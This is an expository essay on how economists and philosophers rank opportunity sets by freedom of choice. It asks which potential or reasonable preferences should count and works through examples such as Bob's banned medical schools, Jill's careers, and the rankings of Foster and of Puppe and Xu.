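# Should only reasonable or widely shared preferences count as what a person could want?

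## What it means to say that a person could want something

Some economists and political philosophers try to measure freedom of choice by asking which of two sets of options leaves a person freer, or better placed to live well. Many of their answers use preferences, since losing an option seems to matter more when someone has reason to want it. Some theorists count only the preferences a person has now. Others also count preferences she could have, so they must explain which preferences those are. Two common answers are that the preferences must be reasonable and that they must occur in some population of real people.

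The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) defines negative liberty as the absence of obstacles, barriers or constraints. A government that closes the medical schools therefore reduces negative liberty whatever anyone thinks of medicine, but the definition does not determine how large the reduction is. A ban on one of forty brands of soap also removes one option. Simply counting options would treat the two losses as equal, so preferences are used to distinguish them.

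### Options, orderings and the best option available

An opportunity set is the collection of options from which a person can choose exactly one. The options are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so a person whose set has only one option has no choice. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2020) uses insurance as an example. A person who can either buy insurance or go without it has the set {buy insurance, skip insurance}, but if she has to buy it, her set is {buy insurance}.

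A preference ordering ranks all the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. It includes options outside the person's opportunity set, so she can rank medicine above farming even if no medical school will ever admit her.

Indirect utility is the value of an opportunity set measured by its best option under one preference ordering. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, scores each option by how many options it beats or ties, counting itself. If a person ranks medicine above teaching and teaching above farming, medicine scores 3, teaching 2 and farming 1. The set {medicine, farming} is then worth 3 to her, and {teaching, farming} is worth 2. The scores reflect only the order of her preferences, so the gap between 3 and 2 does not measure how much more she would enjoy medicine.

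The rationale is that she will take the best option on offer, so the set is worth as much to her as that option. But {medicine} alone also scores 3, the same as all three careers together. Foster shows why this is odd with the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. A world in which civil engineering is the only job open to her has the same indirect utility as one in which she picks it from many attractive occupations.

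### Bob and the medical schools

A second difficulty concerns the preference that supplies the scores. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes Bob, who prefers being a doctor to being a farmer and can become either. A new government then bans all universities that offer medical education. Because Bob can no longer become a doctor, he comes to prefer farming. Costella reports that most political philosophers would deny that he is as free as before.

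Bob originally gives medicine a value of 2 and farming a value of 1, so the ban lowers the value of his opportunity set from 2 to 1. His new preference reverses these values, so farming alone is now worth 2, the same as the old set of two careers. If only his present preference counts, he has lost nothing from the ban and would gain nothing if a later government reopened the schools. The case for lifting a restriction would therefore get weaker as people got used to it.

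The result does not depend on indirect utility. Costella derives it from a rule that Puppe and Xu proposed in 2010, which is to pool the two sets, find the best options in the pool, and count how many each set contains. By Bob's old preference, the larger set contains one best option and the smaller set contains none, but by his new preference each set contains one.

Costella calls the relevant kind of preference an all-things-considered preference, which is the one a person actually holds, and is disposed to act on, after weighing everything she cares about that bears on the choice. The definition doesn't restrict what prompted the weighing, so Bob's new preference qualifies, as his old one did. On her account, a person forms an adaptive preference when she loses the option she ranked best and, because of that loss, comes to rank the best remaining option strictly above the lost one. A man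 who gives up on medicine after a happy summer on a farm ends with the same ranking as Bob, but his preference is not adaptive because it wasn't caused by losing an option.

The best-known discussion of adaptive preferences is Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster gives two reasons not to simply satisfy people's desires in such cases. First, if preferences adapt without limit, every policy satisfies them, so aiming to satisfy them gives no guidance. Second, it is hard to believe that satisfying the adapted preference is good enough, because the fox would have done better with the grapes. Elster had a narrow process in mind, which LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes as an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one cannot have, and as only one form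 of adaptation.

Costella reads Elster as saying that a person like the fox would still take the lost option if it came back. Such a fox is a poor model for Bob, because on her own definition the fox's disposition to choose has not really changed. The difficult case is a Bob who would turn down a place at a reopened medical school.

Some writers defend deliberate adaptation, such as the Stoic and Buddhist practice of ridding oneself of desires, and call the result liberation. Costella sides with most writers on freedom, who follow Ian Carter's reply that calling this state freedom risks masking serious oppression. One can accept Carter's point without denying that Bob is content, because he may be happy as a farmer and still have lost an opportunity.

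### Judging options by preferences a person could have

The usual remedy is to judge Bob's options by several potential preferences, which are orderings he could have, whether or not he has them now. In his case, we can score each set under both strict orderings of his careers.

| Preference ordering | Medicine and farming both open | Farming only |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine above farming | 2 | 1 |
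| Farming above medicine | 2 | 2 |

The ban leaves Bob worse off under one of the two preference orderings and better off under neither. This is true whichever ordering he has today, so a change in his preferences no longer cancels the loss. Costella herself thinks this remedy is unnecessary, because she believes that all-things-considered preferences, used differently, contain enough information to show what he has lost.

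Foster reaches the same device by a different route. In his example, Jill might turn out to prefer teaching to civil engineering, or the reverse. An option she will probably never take is then still worth having, much as flexibility is valuable to anyone planning under uncertainty. If civil engineering is her only option, adding teaching expands her opportunities if at least one of her potential orderings ranks it above engineering, and otherwise leaves them unchanged.

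Jill's preferences are merely unsettled, while Bob's are settled but suspected of having gone wrong. A theorist therefore needs to consider preference orderings that Jill may have when the time comes to choose, and one that Bob used to have and may never have again.

The idea goes back at least to *Evaluating choice* (Jones and Sugden, 1982), in which whether a new option makes a choice more valuable depends on whether it would be reasonable to prefer that option to everything already in the set. According to Costella, the wider literature on ranking sets by the freedom they offer began with a 1990 paper by Pattanaik and Xu, which counted options without using preferences. By 1998, Pattanaik and Xu had turned to the preferences of a reasonable person. That same year, in *The Metric of Opportunity*, Sugden described a growing challenge to the economic tradition of evaluating social arrangements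 by how far they satisfy people's preferences. The challengers wanted to look at people's opportunities instead.

A theory's admissible set consists of the orderings it allows to count, and the verdict on Bob depends entirely on what that set contains. If the ordering with medicine on top is left out, the ban again counts as no loss to him. Admitting every logically possible ordering causes a different problem, illustrated by a case from Jones and Sugden, retold by Gustafsson. The authorities tell a prisoner that they will no longer lock his cell at night, and that guards outside will shoot anyone who leaves. If an ordering with being shot on top is admissible, unlocking the door has increased his opportunities. A usable admissible set therefore has to include more than Bob's present preference but exclude some logically possible orderings.

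### Three senses of "could want"

"Potential preference" is an ambiguous phrase, because a person could want something in at least three senses.

In the psychological sense, a person could want whatever she might actually come to want. Foster's orderings for Jill fit this sense, since any of them may turn out to be hers when she chooses. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, a reply to his critic Schubert, Sugden gives a reason to take such preferences seriously: a person regards the preferences he will act on in future as his own, even if he does not yet know what they will be. What someone might come to want is a question of fact, and evidence about how people change is relevant to it.

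The psychological sense works better for Jill's case than for Bob's. Suppose Bob has adjusted so completely that nothing likely to happen would make him want medicine again. Then he could not, psychologically, want to be a doctor, and the ban again counts as no loss to him. Costella discusses a deeper kind of adjustment, which she calls higher-order adaptation, where society has shaped the concerns that give rise to a person's preferences. Her example is a woman in a conservative society who finds a mini-skirt worse than a long dress in every respect she cares about. Thorough oppression can narrow what its victims are able to want, and an admissible set based on their psychology would narrow too.

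In the normative sense, a person could want whatever it would make sense for her to want. Wanting to be a doctor makes sense, whatever has happened to Bob. Pattanaik and Xu, whom Gustafsson quotes, held that an added option does not increase freedom if it is strictly worse than something already available under "every possible preference ordering of a reasonable person". Gustafsson himself describes preferences as rationally permitted or rationally required. Preferring to buy insurance is rationally permitted, and so is preferring to go without it, because a person can weigh cost against risk either way. Preferring free insurance to paying for it is rationally required. Such a standard settles the prisoner's case, since staying in the cell is the only sensible preference. But somebody has to set the standard, and no survey could establish that it is correct.

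In the statistical sense, a person could want whatever people actually want. An ordering is admissible if enough members of some population hold it, which surveys or records of people's choices can show. Many people want to practise medicine and almost nobody wants to be shot by prison guards, so this sense also gives the expected answer in both cases, at least in an ordinary population.

The literature often conflates the senses. Costella's survey of it lists two ways to explain what "reasonable" preferences are: those a person could have in the future, and those held by a relevant share of society. But a preference can fit one sense and not another. Hardly anyone wants to cast church bells for a living, yet the wish makes sense, and a particular accountant may never be able to form it. Most people in a town might also distrust anything free and prefer to pay for a policy they could have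 at no charge, which would be irrational by Gustafsson's standard even though the preference is common.

A theorist's other views can also rule out one of the senses. In *Measuring Opportunity*, Sugden proposes to measure a person's opportunity to satisfy preferences in general, rather than the preferences he actually has. He starts from the view, associated with Hume, that desires cannot be rationally appraised. On that view, no preference ordering can be excluded as unreasonable. Excluding any ordering would require other grounds, such as how people actually choose.

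### Valuing options and guessing wants

A list of possible preferences can help someone value a person's options, as in Bob's case, or guess what a particular person wants.

Suppose a careers adviser must enroll Jill on a course before she can be reached. Nine in ten graduates with her record prefer engineering to teaching, so engineering is the sensible guess. If Jill then says that she prefers teaching, the adviser should drop the guess because it has turned out to be false. Someone assessing the value of her options has no such reason to drop the ordering that puts engineering first, because the purpose is to see how well the options would serve her under preferences other than the one she reports today. If a sincere report were enough to remove every rival ordering, Bob's announcement that he now prefers farming would remove the ordering with medicine on top, and the remedy would fail.

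Leaving out an ordering has different consequences in a guess about what someone wants than in a valuation. An adviser who never considered that Jill might prefer teaching will misread whatever she does, however long they have known each other. An official who leaves the same ordering out of a valuation may know what Jill wants and still record no loss when the teaching colleges close. Weights also differ, because a weight in a guess is the probability that the ordering is hers, while a weight in a valuation expresses how much the ordering should matter, which may or may not depend on how likely or common it is.

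Foster mainly interprets the potential orderings as preferences among which Jill is still undecided, which partly fits both uses. The spare options are valuable to her as a hedge until her preference is known. Hedging cannot explain what Bob has lost, because he has made up his mind. Foster allows that the set may have other interpretations, and his formal results do not depend on the one he favours.

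For either use, a theorist has to decide which orderings to include in the admissible set and how much weight to give each. In Bob's case, suppose the scores in the table are amounts, which is a stronger assumption than the orderings alone support. Suppose also that the ordering with medicine on top has a weight of *w* and the other has a weight of 1 − *w*. The set with both careers then has a value of 2*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2, and farming alone has a value of *w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 − *w*, so the ban reduces the value of Bob's options by *w*. A theorist who counts only his present preference sets *w* at 0. One who gives both orderings equal weight sets it at 0.5. In a farming country where one person in ten would rather be a doctor, a theorist who weights the orderings by how many people hold each sets it at 0.1.

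## From a set of possible preferences to a ranking of options

Bob's case was easy to judge because the ban left him worse off under one of the two orderings and better off under neither. When a change leaves someone better off under some admissible orderings and worse off under others, a theorist needs a rule for deriving a ranking of opportunity sets from the admissible orderings. Some economists compare the opportunity sets under one ordering at a time, and others count options.

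### Foster's effective freedom ranking

To compare two opportunity sets A and B, Foster takes one admissible ordering and finds the best option in each set. He repeats this for every other admissible ordering. If the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in B every time, A offers at least as much freedom as B. If it is also strictly better at least once, A offers strictly more. Foster calls this the effective freedom ranking and writes it R*. With admissible orderings R1 to Rm, the definition is:

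Set A ranks at least as high as set B (written A R* B) if and only if, for each possible preference ordering Rj, A contains an option that is at least as good under Rj as every option in B.

The best option in A can differ from one ordering to the next. Foster's example is Kamala, who on some nights wants a film with plenty of dancing and few fights, and on other nights wants the reverse. Her two orderings rank four films in opposite orders, so no film ranks above another in both. But a choice between the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting gives her more freedom than a choice between the two middle films, because on any night she prefers one of the first pair to both of the middle films.

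This way of comparing sets suits someone who receives her opportunity set, then discovers her preference, and then chooses. Amartya Sen proposed a stricter test for someone who must choose before she knows her preference. On his test, A offers at least as much freedom as B only if a single option in A is at least as good as everything in B under every admissible ordering. None of Kamala's four films is at least as good as the other three under every admissible ordering, so her set does not offer at least as much freedom as itself. Foster points out that the relation also lacks several other properties one would expect of a ranking.

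The effective freedom ranking is also incomplete. If set A does better than set B under one ordering and worse under another, neither offers at least as much freedom as the other, so the two are not comparable. A single ordering can block a comparison, however few people hold it.

### One ordering, or all of them

Suppose the admissible set contains just one ordering. Then R* is the indirect utility ranking, and it has no gaps.

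At the other extreme, a theorist could admit every logically possible ordering. The effective freedom ranking then becomes set inclusion, under which a set offers at least as much freedom as its own subsets and no other sets. This is because if set B contains an option that set A lacks, some logically possible ordering puts that option strictly above all others, and A does worse than B under that ordering. A choice among all the professions in the country would therefore not rank above a set whose only option is being shot by prison guards.

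Foster adapts an example from Sen to show how much a little agreement between these extremes can help rank sets of options. Three options are great, terrific and wonderful, and three others are bad, awful and dismal. Every admissible ordering puts each of the first three above each of the last three, with no other restrictions. Any set with at least one good option then ranks above any set with none, and adding a bad option to a set that already has a good one makes no difference. Two sets that both contain good options are compared by inclusion, counting only their good options. A theorist can therefore rule out the absurd verdict about the prison guards without deciding how anyone should rank the professions.

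### Three careers and three orderings

Suppose Jill, the new graduate, could have three careers: engineering (*a*), teaching (*b*) and casting church bells (*c*). Consider three orderings of them:

- P1 ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*.
- P2 ranks *b* above *a* and *a* above *c*.
- P3 ranks *c* above *a* and *a* above *b*.

The table gives each set's indirect utility, scored as before by how many options its best one beats or ties.

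| Opportunity set | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| {*b*} | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| {*c*} | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| {*a*, *b*} | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| {*a*, *c*} | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| {*b*, *c*} | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | 3 | 3 | 3 |

One set of options offers at least as much freedom as another if it scores at least as high under every preference ordering the theorist admits.

If the theorist admits only P1, {*a*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*} both score 3, so Jill loses no freedom if engineering (*a*) is the only career open to her. If the theorist also admits P2, adding teaching (*b*) increases her freedom, because {*a*} scores 3 under P1 and 2 under P2, while {*a*, *b*} scores 3 under both. Adding bell-casting (*c*) still makes no difference, since {*a*, *b*, *c*} also scores 3 under both. {*c*} offers strictly less freedom than either {*a*} or {*b*}.

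Admitting P3 changes both of these verdicts about *c*, although nothing about Jill or the careers has changed. With all three orderings admitted, {*a*, *b*} scores 2 in the last column and {*a*, *b*, *c*} scores 3, so bell-casting adds freedom. {*c*} is also no longer worse than {*a*} or {*b*}, because P3 ranks *c* above both *a* and *b*. Whether Jill loses any freedom when the last bell foundry closes, with the other two careers still open, depends entirely on whether P3 is in the admissible set.

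Admitting more orderings makes more options count, but it also leaves more pairs of sets unranked. The seven sets in the table form 21 pairs. The effective freedom ranking covers all 21 with P1 alone, 17 with P1 and P2, and 12 with all three orderings. Those 12 are exactly the pairs in which one set contains the other.

Three orderings are therefore enough to reduce the ranking to set inclusion, although three options have 13 possible orderings if we allow ties. This is because the earlier proof requires only that, for each option, at least one admissible ordering puts it strictly on top. A theorist could reject most of the logically possible orderings and still get no more verdicts than someone who rejected none.

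### Filling the gaps by counting

Foster closes the gaps by counting options. He first defines a set's effective opportunity set. An option belongs to it if, under each admissible ordering, the original set has something at least as good. Suppose Jill can only be an engineer, and the theorist admits P1 and P2. Bell-casting is effectively available to her, because engineering is better under both orderings. Teaching is not, because P2 ranks it above engineering. Her effective opportunity set is {*a*, *c*}, so the count is 2.

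| Opportunity set | Count with P1 | Count with P1 and P2 | Count with P1, P2 and P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| {*b*} | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {*c*} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {*a*, *b*} | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| {*a*, *c*} | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| {*b*, *c*} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The count never contradicts the effective freedom ranking. If A offers strictly more freedom than B under R*, it has a higher count, and if they offer the same freedom they have the same count. Pairs that were not comparable now get a verdict, so {*a*} and {*b*} tie in the middle column. (Kenneth Arrow filled the gaps differently, by giving each ordering a probability.)

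Under R*, if A offers at least as much freedom as B and at least as much as D, it also offers at least as much as B and D combined. The count completes the ranking but breaks this rule. In the last column, {*a*} ties with {*b*} and with {*c*}, but it has a lower count than {*b*, *c*}.

The first column gives the indirect utility ranking, and the last gives the number of options in each set. Foster concludes that valuing only the best option and counting all the options are the two extremes of one method. Valuing only the best option fits the case where the theorist knows exactly which preference the person will have, and counting fits the case where he knows nothing about it.

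The plain count has its own defence, which does not mention preferences. In 1990, Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that it is the only ranking that satisfies three conditions:

- Any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, since neither leaves a choice.
- Two options offer strictly more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing one that they share, does not change which offers more.

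Together, the conditions rank sets by the number of options they contain. The sets {*a*} and {*b*} tie by the first condition. Adding *c* to both leaves them tied, so {*a*, *c*} ties with {*b*, *c*}. Repeating this step shows that all sets of the same size tie, and the second condition then puts larger sets above smaller ones. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the result a "naive principle".

Foster tests which condition is responsible for ranking sets by counting their options. He weakens the second so that adding an option can't make a set worse but needn't make it better, and he drops the half of the third that concerns removing options. The rankings that meet these weaker conditions all count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. So even much weaker conditions lead to counting as long as the first one stays. That condition makes preferences irrelevant because it treats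 being a doctor and being shot as equally good when each is the only option.

### Counting only the options someone would choose

If counting every option is naive, one could count only the options that at least one admissible ordering ranks best in the set. By this measure, a person can become less free when she gains an option that everyone prefers. For example, a person might be able to get any of six jobs: a permanent hospital post, temporary posts on three different wards, a job on a farm, and a job in a boatyard. There are five admissible orderings. Three rank the permanent post first, each with a different ward post second. The fourth ranks the farm first and the fifth ranks the boatyard first, both with the permanent post second.

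If only the three ward posts are open to her, each is best under some ordering, so the count is 3. The hospital then offers her the permanent post too. All five orderings rank it above every ward post, so it is now the only option that any ordering ranks best, and the count falls to 1. Her measured freedom has dropped, even though she has gained a better option and kept the other three. Counting every option avoids this fall, since the total rises from 3 to 4, but that total would also rise if she gained the option of being shot.

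In *On Preference and Freedom* (1998), Pattanaik and Xu examined rankings that use the preference orderings a reasonable person may have, and derived several rules from different sets of axioms. In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings* (2010), Puppe and Xu restate one of these rules, which avoids the fall by comparing each option with the rival set. An option in A earns a point if some admissible ordering ranks it best in A and some admissible ordering ranks it best when we add only that option to B. Options in B earn points in the same way, and the set with more points offers more freedom.

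Let A be the four hospital posts and B the three ward posts. The permanent post passes both tests, which gives A one point. The ward posts add no points to either set. In A they are never best, and in B they fail the second test because the permanent post is better than they are when we add them to A. The larger set, A, therefore ranks higher, with one point to B's zero.

Puppe and Xu propose a simpler rule based on essential options. An option is essential in a set if removing it would reduce the freedom that the set offers. Using this definition alone to measure freedom would be circular, since we need a freedom ranking to find the essential options. With multiple preferences, we can instead call an option essential if some admissible ordering ranks it best in the set. Puppe and Xu then compare A and B as in Bob's case, by pooling the two sets and counting how many of the pool's essential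 options each contains.

In the hospital case, the pool contains the four hospital posts, and only the permanent post is essential. Only the larger set contains that post, so the larger set offers more freedom. Under this rule, adding options never makes someone less free, because if A contains B, every essential option in B is also in A.

The 1998 and 2010 rules can still disagree. Puppe and Xu give an example that we can relabel as a choice between A = {*p*, *q*, *r*} and B = {*s*, *t*}, with four admissible orderings, here from best to worst:

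| Ordering | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First | *p*, *s*, *t*, *q*, *r* |
| Second | *p*, *q*, *r*, *t*, *s* |
| Third | *s*, *r*, *q*, *t*, *p* |
| Fourth | *t*, *q*, *p*, *r*, *s* |

Across the pool, only *p*, *s* and *t* ever rank first. B contains two of them, so it offers more freedom under the 2010 rule. Under the 1998 rule, A offers more freedom, by three points to two, because *q* and *r* also earn points.

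The disagreement over *q* arises because it takes two orderings to qualify it. The fourth ordering ranks *q* best in A but puts *t* above it. The second ranks *q* above everything in B but puts *p* above it. No single ordering makes *q* the best option in the pool, so Puppe and Xu ignore it. One defense is that someone who had all five options would never choose *q*. But the person will not have all five. If she gets A and turns out to have the fourth ordering, she will choose *q*, which is a reason to count it.

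Romero-Medina, an economist at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, extends the idea of a common pool by arguing that an option gives a meaningful choice only if a reasonable person could select it from the set of all possible alternatives. His basic rule counts the options in each set that meet this standard. Among the six jobs, those are the permanent post, the farm and the boatyard. Adding the permanent post to the three ward posts therefore raises the count from 0 to 1, as it should. But a person with three ward posts and a person with one both have a count of 0, because a better job exists, even if neither can get it.

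### When the rankings go round in a circle

Puppe and Xu's rule has a more serious problem. Suppose we compare three sets of jobs. The first contains the three ward posts, the second contains the farm and the boatyard, and the third contains only the permanent post.

When we pool the ward posts with the farm and the boatyard, every job is essential, meaning that it is best under some ordering, so the ward posts win by three to two. Every job is also essential when we pool the farm and the boatyard with the permanent post, so the farm and the boatyard win by two to one. But when we pool the permanent post with the ward posts, only the permanent post is essential, so it wins by one to nil. By this count, the ward posts offer more freedom than the farm and the boatyard, which offer more than the permanent post, which offers more than the ward posts.

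An official who has to pick the set that leaves the person freest will find that each of the three ranks below another. Puppe and Xu use a six-option example with the same structure to prove that such cycles are possible. The 1998 rule they quote gives the same three results here, so it also produces a cycle.

Even two orderings can produce a ranking that is not transitive. If a theorist admits only P1 and P3 in Jill's case, {*a*} beats {*b*}, because both orderings put engineering above teaching. But {*c*} ties with both {*a*} and {*b*}, because the orderings disagree about how it compares with each. So {*b*} offers at least as much freedom as {*c*}, and {*c*} at least as much as {*a*}. Transitivity would then require {*b*} to offer at least as much as {*a*}, but it offers less.

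Puppe and Xu show that their rule is transitive exactly when there is a single ordering, with ties allowed, whose best options in each set are the essential options there. With P1 and P2, such an ordering exists, with engineering and teaching tied above bell-casting. With P1, P2 and P3, all three careers tie. With only P1 and P3, no such ordering exists. The ordering does not have to be Jill's own preference, or anyone's, but requiring one restricts which preferences the admissible set can combine. Puppe and Xu say that this gives their results an "impossibility flavor", and they suggest using more information than essential options provide.

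That missing information includes how similar the options are. Puppe and Xu attribute this omission mainly to one of their axioms, under which inessential options never affect the ranking. The three ward posts count as three options even though they may differ very little, which is why they rank above the farm and the boatyard.

Foster's rankings contain no cycles. The effective freedom ranking places the permanent post above the ward posts and does not rank the other two pairs. His count is 4 for the permanent post, because the three ward posts are effectively available to anyone who has it. The count is 3 for the ward posts and 2 for the farm and the boatyard.

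But those numbers depend on which jobs the theorist lists. If we leave out the ward posts, the permanent post's count is only 1, while the farm and the boatyard still have 2, so the ranking reverses. A person choosing between the permanent post and the other two jobs would never take a ward post, and whether we list them should not matter to her. Foster's count avoids the cycle by giving each set a fixed number, but that number includes options she does not have and would not want.

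### Working back from a ranking to the preferences behind it

The approaches discussed so far start with a set of admissible preferences and use it to rank option sets. One can also start with judgements about which option sets offer more freedom and ask what preferences could underlie them. *Freedom of Opportunity*, Ryan's (2012) survey of the field, contrasts Pattanaik and Xu's 1998 approach, which starts from a given set of orderings, with work that infers the orderings from axioms.

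A 1979 result by the economist David Kreps gives a test for whether a ranking could come from a single ordering. A complete and transitive ranking is an indirect utility ranking for some ordering exactly when it meets one condition: if A offers at least as much freedom as B, then adding B's options to A makes no difference. Foster's count with P1 and P2 fails this test because it puts {*a*} level with {*b*} but {*a*, *b*} above both. Someone who judges Jill's options in this way must have more than one ordering in mind, or must value something besides getting the best option.

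*On the Multi-Preference Approach to Evaluating Opportunities* (Nehring and Puppe, 1999) uses two axioms and another of Kreps's results to represent rankings of opportunity sets in terms of several orderings. The same mathematics fits both a person who is unsure what she will want and a theorist who thinks certain preferences ought to count. Nehring and Puppe therefore suggest a further condition, "closedness under compromise", to distinguish the interpretation based on uncertainty from normative ones.

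Puppe and Xu use a related theorem by Aizerman and Malishevski about lists of essential options. Such a list fits some finite admissible set if and only if it meets two conditions. First, an option that is essential in a set must also be essential in any subset that contains it. A theorist would break this condition by holding that bell-casting is essential for Jill when she can also teach or be an engineer, but not when engineering is the only alternative, since an ordering that ranks bell-casting above both other careers must rank it above engineering. Second, removing inessential options must not make any other option essential.

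These conditions can expose inconsistent judgements, but they do not identify a unique admissible set. Admitting P1, P2 and P3 makes every career essential in every set that contains it, and so does admitting all 13 possible orderings of the three careers. The list of essential options therefore does not show whether a theorist has admitted three orderings or thirteen. The conditions also do not settle whether P3 belongs in the admissible set. A theorist who admits only P1 and P2 meets them, and so does one who adds P3, although the two disagree about whether Jill loses anything when the bell foundry closes.

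## Counting only reasonable preferences

Many theorists would admit P3, the ordering that puts bell-casting first, if it would be reasonable for a person to rank the careers that way, and leave it out if not. They apply the same test to every other ordering.

### What goes wrong when every ordering counts

Sen's six options show why a theorist might leave some orderings out. Three of the options are excellent (great, terrific and wonderful) and three are dreadful (bad, awful and dismal). If we allow ties, there are 4,683 ways to rank six options, and in 1,861 of them only dreadful options come first. Under those orderings, a person who can choose among the dreadful options does better than a person who can choose among the excellent ones. If all 4,683 orderings count, the effective freedom ranking therefore puts neither set above the other. Counting effectively available options ranks the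 two sets equally, because each has three.

Foster's restriction requires all the excellent options to rank above all the dreadful ones. This leaves 169 orderings, since there are 13 ways to rank each group of three. The excellent set does better under every one of them. Its count rises to 6, because a person who has the excellent options effectively has the dreadful ones too. The dreadful set's count stays at 3, so even {great} by itself, with a count of 4, now ranks above it.

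The restriction settles many other comparisons. Six options form 63 opportunity sets, which form 1,953 pairs. When every ordering counts, the effective freedom ranking covers only the 602 pairs in which one set contains the other. When only the 169 orderings count, it covers 1,368 pairs.

A measure that admits every preference ordering also counts useless additions as increases in freedom. Gustafsson quotes Sen's example of a person who can have a certain car and is then also offered a similar car with a defective gearbox. Sen thought that she could judge, "without being absurdly idiosyncratic", that her opportunities had not improved. But some logically possible ordering ranks the defective car first, so if every ordering counts, the added option makes her freer.

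Gustafsson supports Sen's verdict with a two-step argument. Suppose a person can get one insurance policy for free. Adding two more free policies that differ from it only in ways no rational person would care about doesn't make her choice any more valuable. Making those two options worse, so that one becomes a policy she has to pay for and the other becomes no insurance at all, can't make her choice more valuable either. The set {get free insurance, buy insurance, skip insurance} is therefore worth no more to her as a choice than {get free insurance}.

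The philosopher Thomas Hurka disagrees, because he holds that agency is an ideal that people realise by making a difference to the world, and that refusing an option is one way of doing so. Someone with ten options instead of only the best of them can "say no nine times". Gustafsson replies with the example of an employer who lets an employee cut her own salary to any lower figure. She gains many options to refuse, but it is hard to see what is valuable about having them. Gustafsson grants that her freedom of choice has increased in some sense. His reply therefore supports leaving out unreasonable preferences when measuring how valuable a choice is, but it is less effective against someone who only wants to know how much choice there is.

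### The reasonable person

Romero-Medina (1998), in *More on Preference and Freedom*, quotes two early statements of the standard. Jones and Sugden wrote in 1982 that a choice contributes little if "any reasonable person would be indifferent between two particular alternatives". A choice between two identical tins of soup is an example. Pattanaik and Xu judged freedom by "the preference orderings that a reasonable person in the agent's situation can possibly have", rather than by the preferences that people actually have or will have in future.

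The words "can possibly have" mean that an ordering qualifies if a single reasonable person could hold it, even if most would not. P3 therefore qualifies if one reasonable bell-caster could hold it. Neither statement explains what makes a person reasonable, and Costella says the notion is loosely conceived in this literature.

Jones and Sugden also discovered that valuing choices in this way conflicts with another common belief, that a person with only one option has no freedom of choice. Gustafsson proves a version of their result from weaker assumptions. We can illustrate his proof with Sugden's example of a dental operation that comes in three versions. One is painful but has no side effects, one is painless but has side effects, and one has neither drawback.

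1. Reasonable people could disagree about the two flawed versions, so a choice between them is more valuable than having only the painful one.
2. Adding the flawless version to the two flawed ones cannot make the choice less valuable.
3. Every reasonable person prefers the flawless version, so a choice among all three is no more valuable than having the flawless one alone.
4. It follows that having only the flawless version offers a more valuable freedom of choice than having only the painful one. But a patient in either position has no choice at all.

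Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice is not valuable for its own sake. Jones and Sugden concluded that "value of choice" covers two things. A set of options can be valuable because it can satisfy many different reasonable preferences, or because it requires the person to make a significant choice. Gustafsson answers that the contradiction returns once we consider the overall value of the choice, counting both.

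A theorist who only wants to know how well a set can satisfy reasonable preferences can avoid the contradiction by accepting that some single options are better than others. Foster's ranking, for example, places the flawless operation above the painful one. Romero-Medina supports this view with an example of two people who must each read a particular book. One must read a telephone directory, and the other must read a book that a reasonable person might have chosen from all the books ever written. Neither has a choice, but he thinks only the second person has something to read.

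### One standard for everyone, or one for each person

On what Costella calls an objective account, the same standard of reasonableness applies to everyone, so some things make no sense for anybody to want. Romero-Medina states a very weak version, on which a reasonable person may have any preference that is "not contradictory or illogical". This excludes almost nothing, because a preference ordering is consistent by definition. All 4,683 orderings of Sen's six options would pass, including those that rank the dismal option above the great one, even though that preference may be baffling.

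To exclude more, a theorist has to take a view about what is good. Gustafsson suggests one way to do this when options are good or bad in several respects that have no common measure. On this proposal, reason requires a person to like one option at least as much as another if it is at least as good in every respect, and permits her to do so if it is at least as good in one. The flawless operation is at least as good as the others on both pain and side effects, so a reasonable patient can't prefer a flawed one to it. Each flawed operation is better than the other in one respect, so she can rank those two either way.

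In Jill's case, the result of this test depends on which respects the theorist lists. If the list includes craftsmanship, bell-casting may well beat both engineering and teaching in that respect, and P3 is then reasonable. If the list includes only pay and job security, bell-casting probably loses on both, and P3 is excluded. Two theorists can therefore apply the test correctly and still disagree about whether P3 is reasonable, because they have different views about what makes a career good.

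Other standards depend on the person. Suppose the painless operation leaves the patient's fingertips numb for a year. Most patients could reasonably prefer either this or the painful operation. A concert violinist would lose a year's work, so perhaps the only reasonable preference for her is for the painful one. If she can already have that, offering her the painless operation adds nothing to her opportunities, though it would add something for most other patients. Gustafsson leaves open whether rational requirements vary from person to person in this way, but notes that if they do, the same options can give two people choices of different value.

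A person-relative standard can take account of things that an objective standard ignores, but the theorist has to decide which facts about the person matter. Costella's survey mentions standards based on the preferences a person could hold in future and standards based on her social group. These can conflict. For example, a girl might live in a remote valley where every woman farms, but will probably leave for a city when she is eighteen. A preference for medicine over farming looks strange by the standard of her group, but sensible given the preferences she is likely to form in the city.

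### Options, orderings and reasons

Theorists also differ over what "reasonable" describes. It can apply to an option, a whole preference ordering, or someone's reasons for that ordering, and a case can be reasonable in one of these senses but not in another.

Romero-Medina applies the word "reasonable" to options, while Pattanaik and Xu apply it to preference orderings. He illustrates the difference with an example in which the possible outcomes are life in prison, beheading, hanging and the electric chair. One condemned person can choose among the three methods of execution, and another can choose only between hanging and the electric chair. Suppose that every reasonable person would rank life in prison first but might rank the three methods in any order. Under Pattanaik and Xu's rules, the person with three methods has more freedom, because each method is the best available under some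 reasonable ordering. Under Romero-Medina's basic rule, both people score zero, because no reasonable person would choose any of the methods if life in prison were possible.

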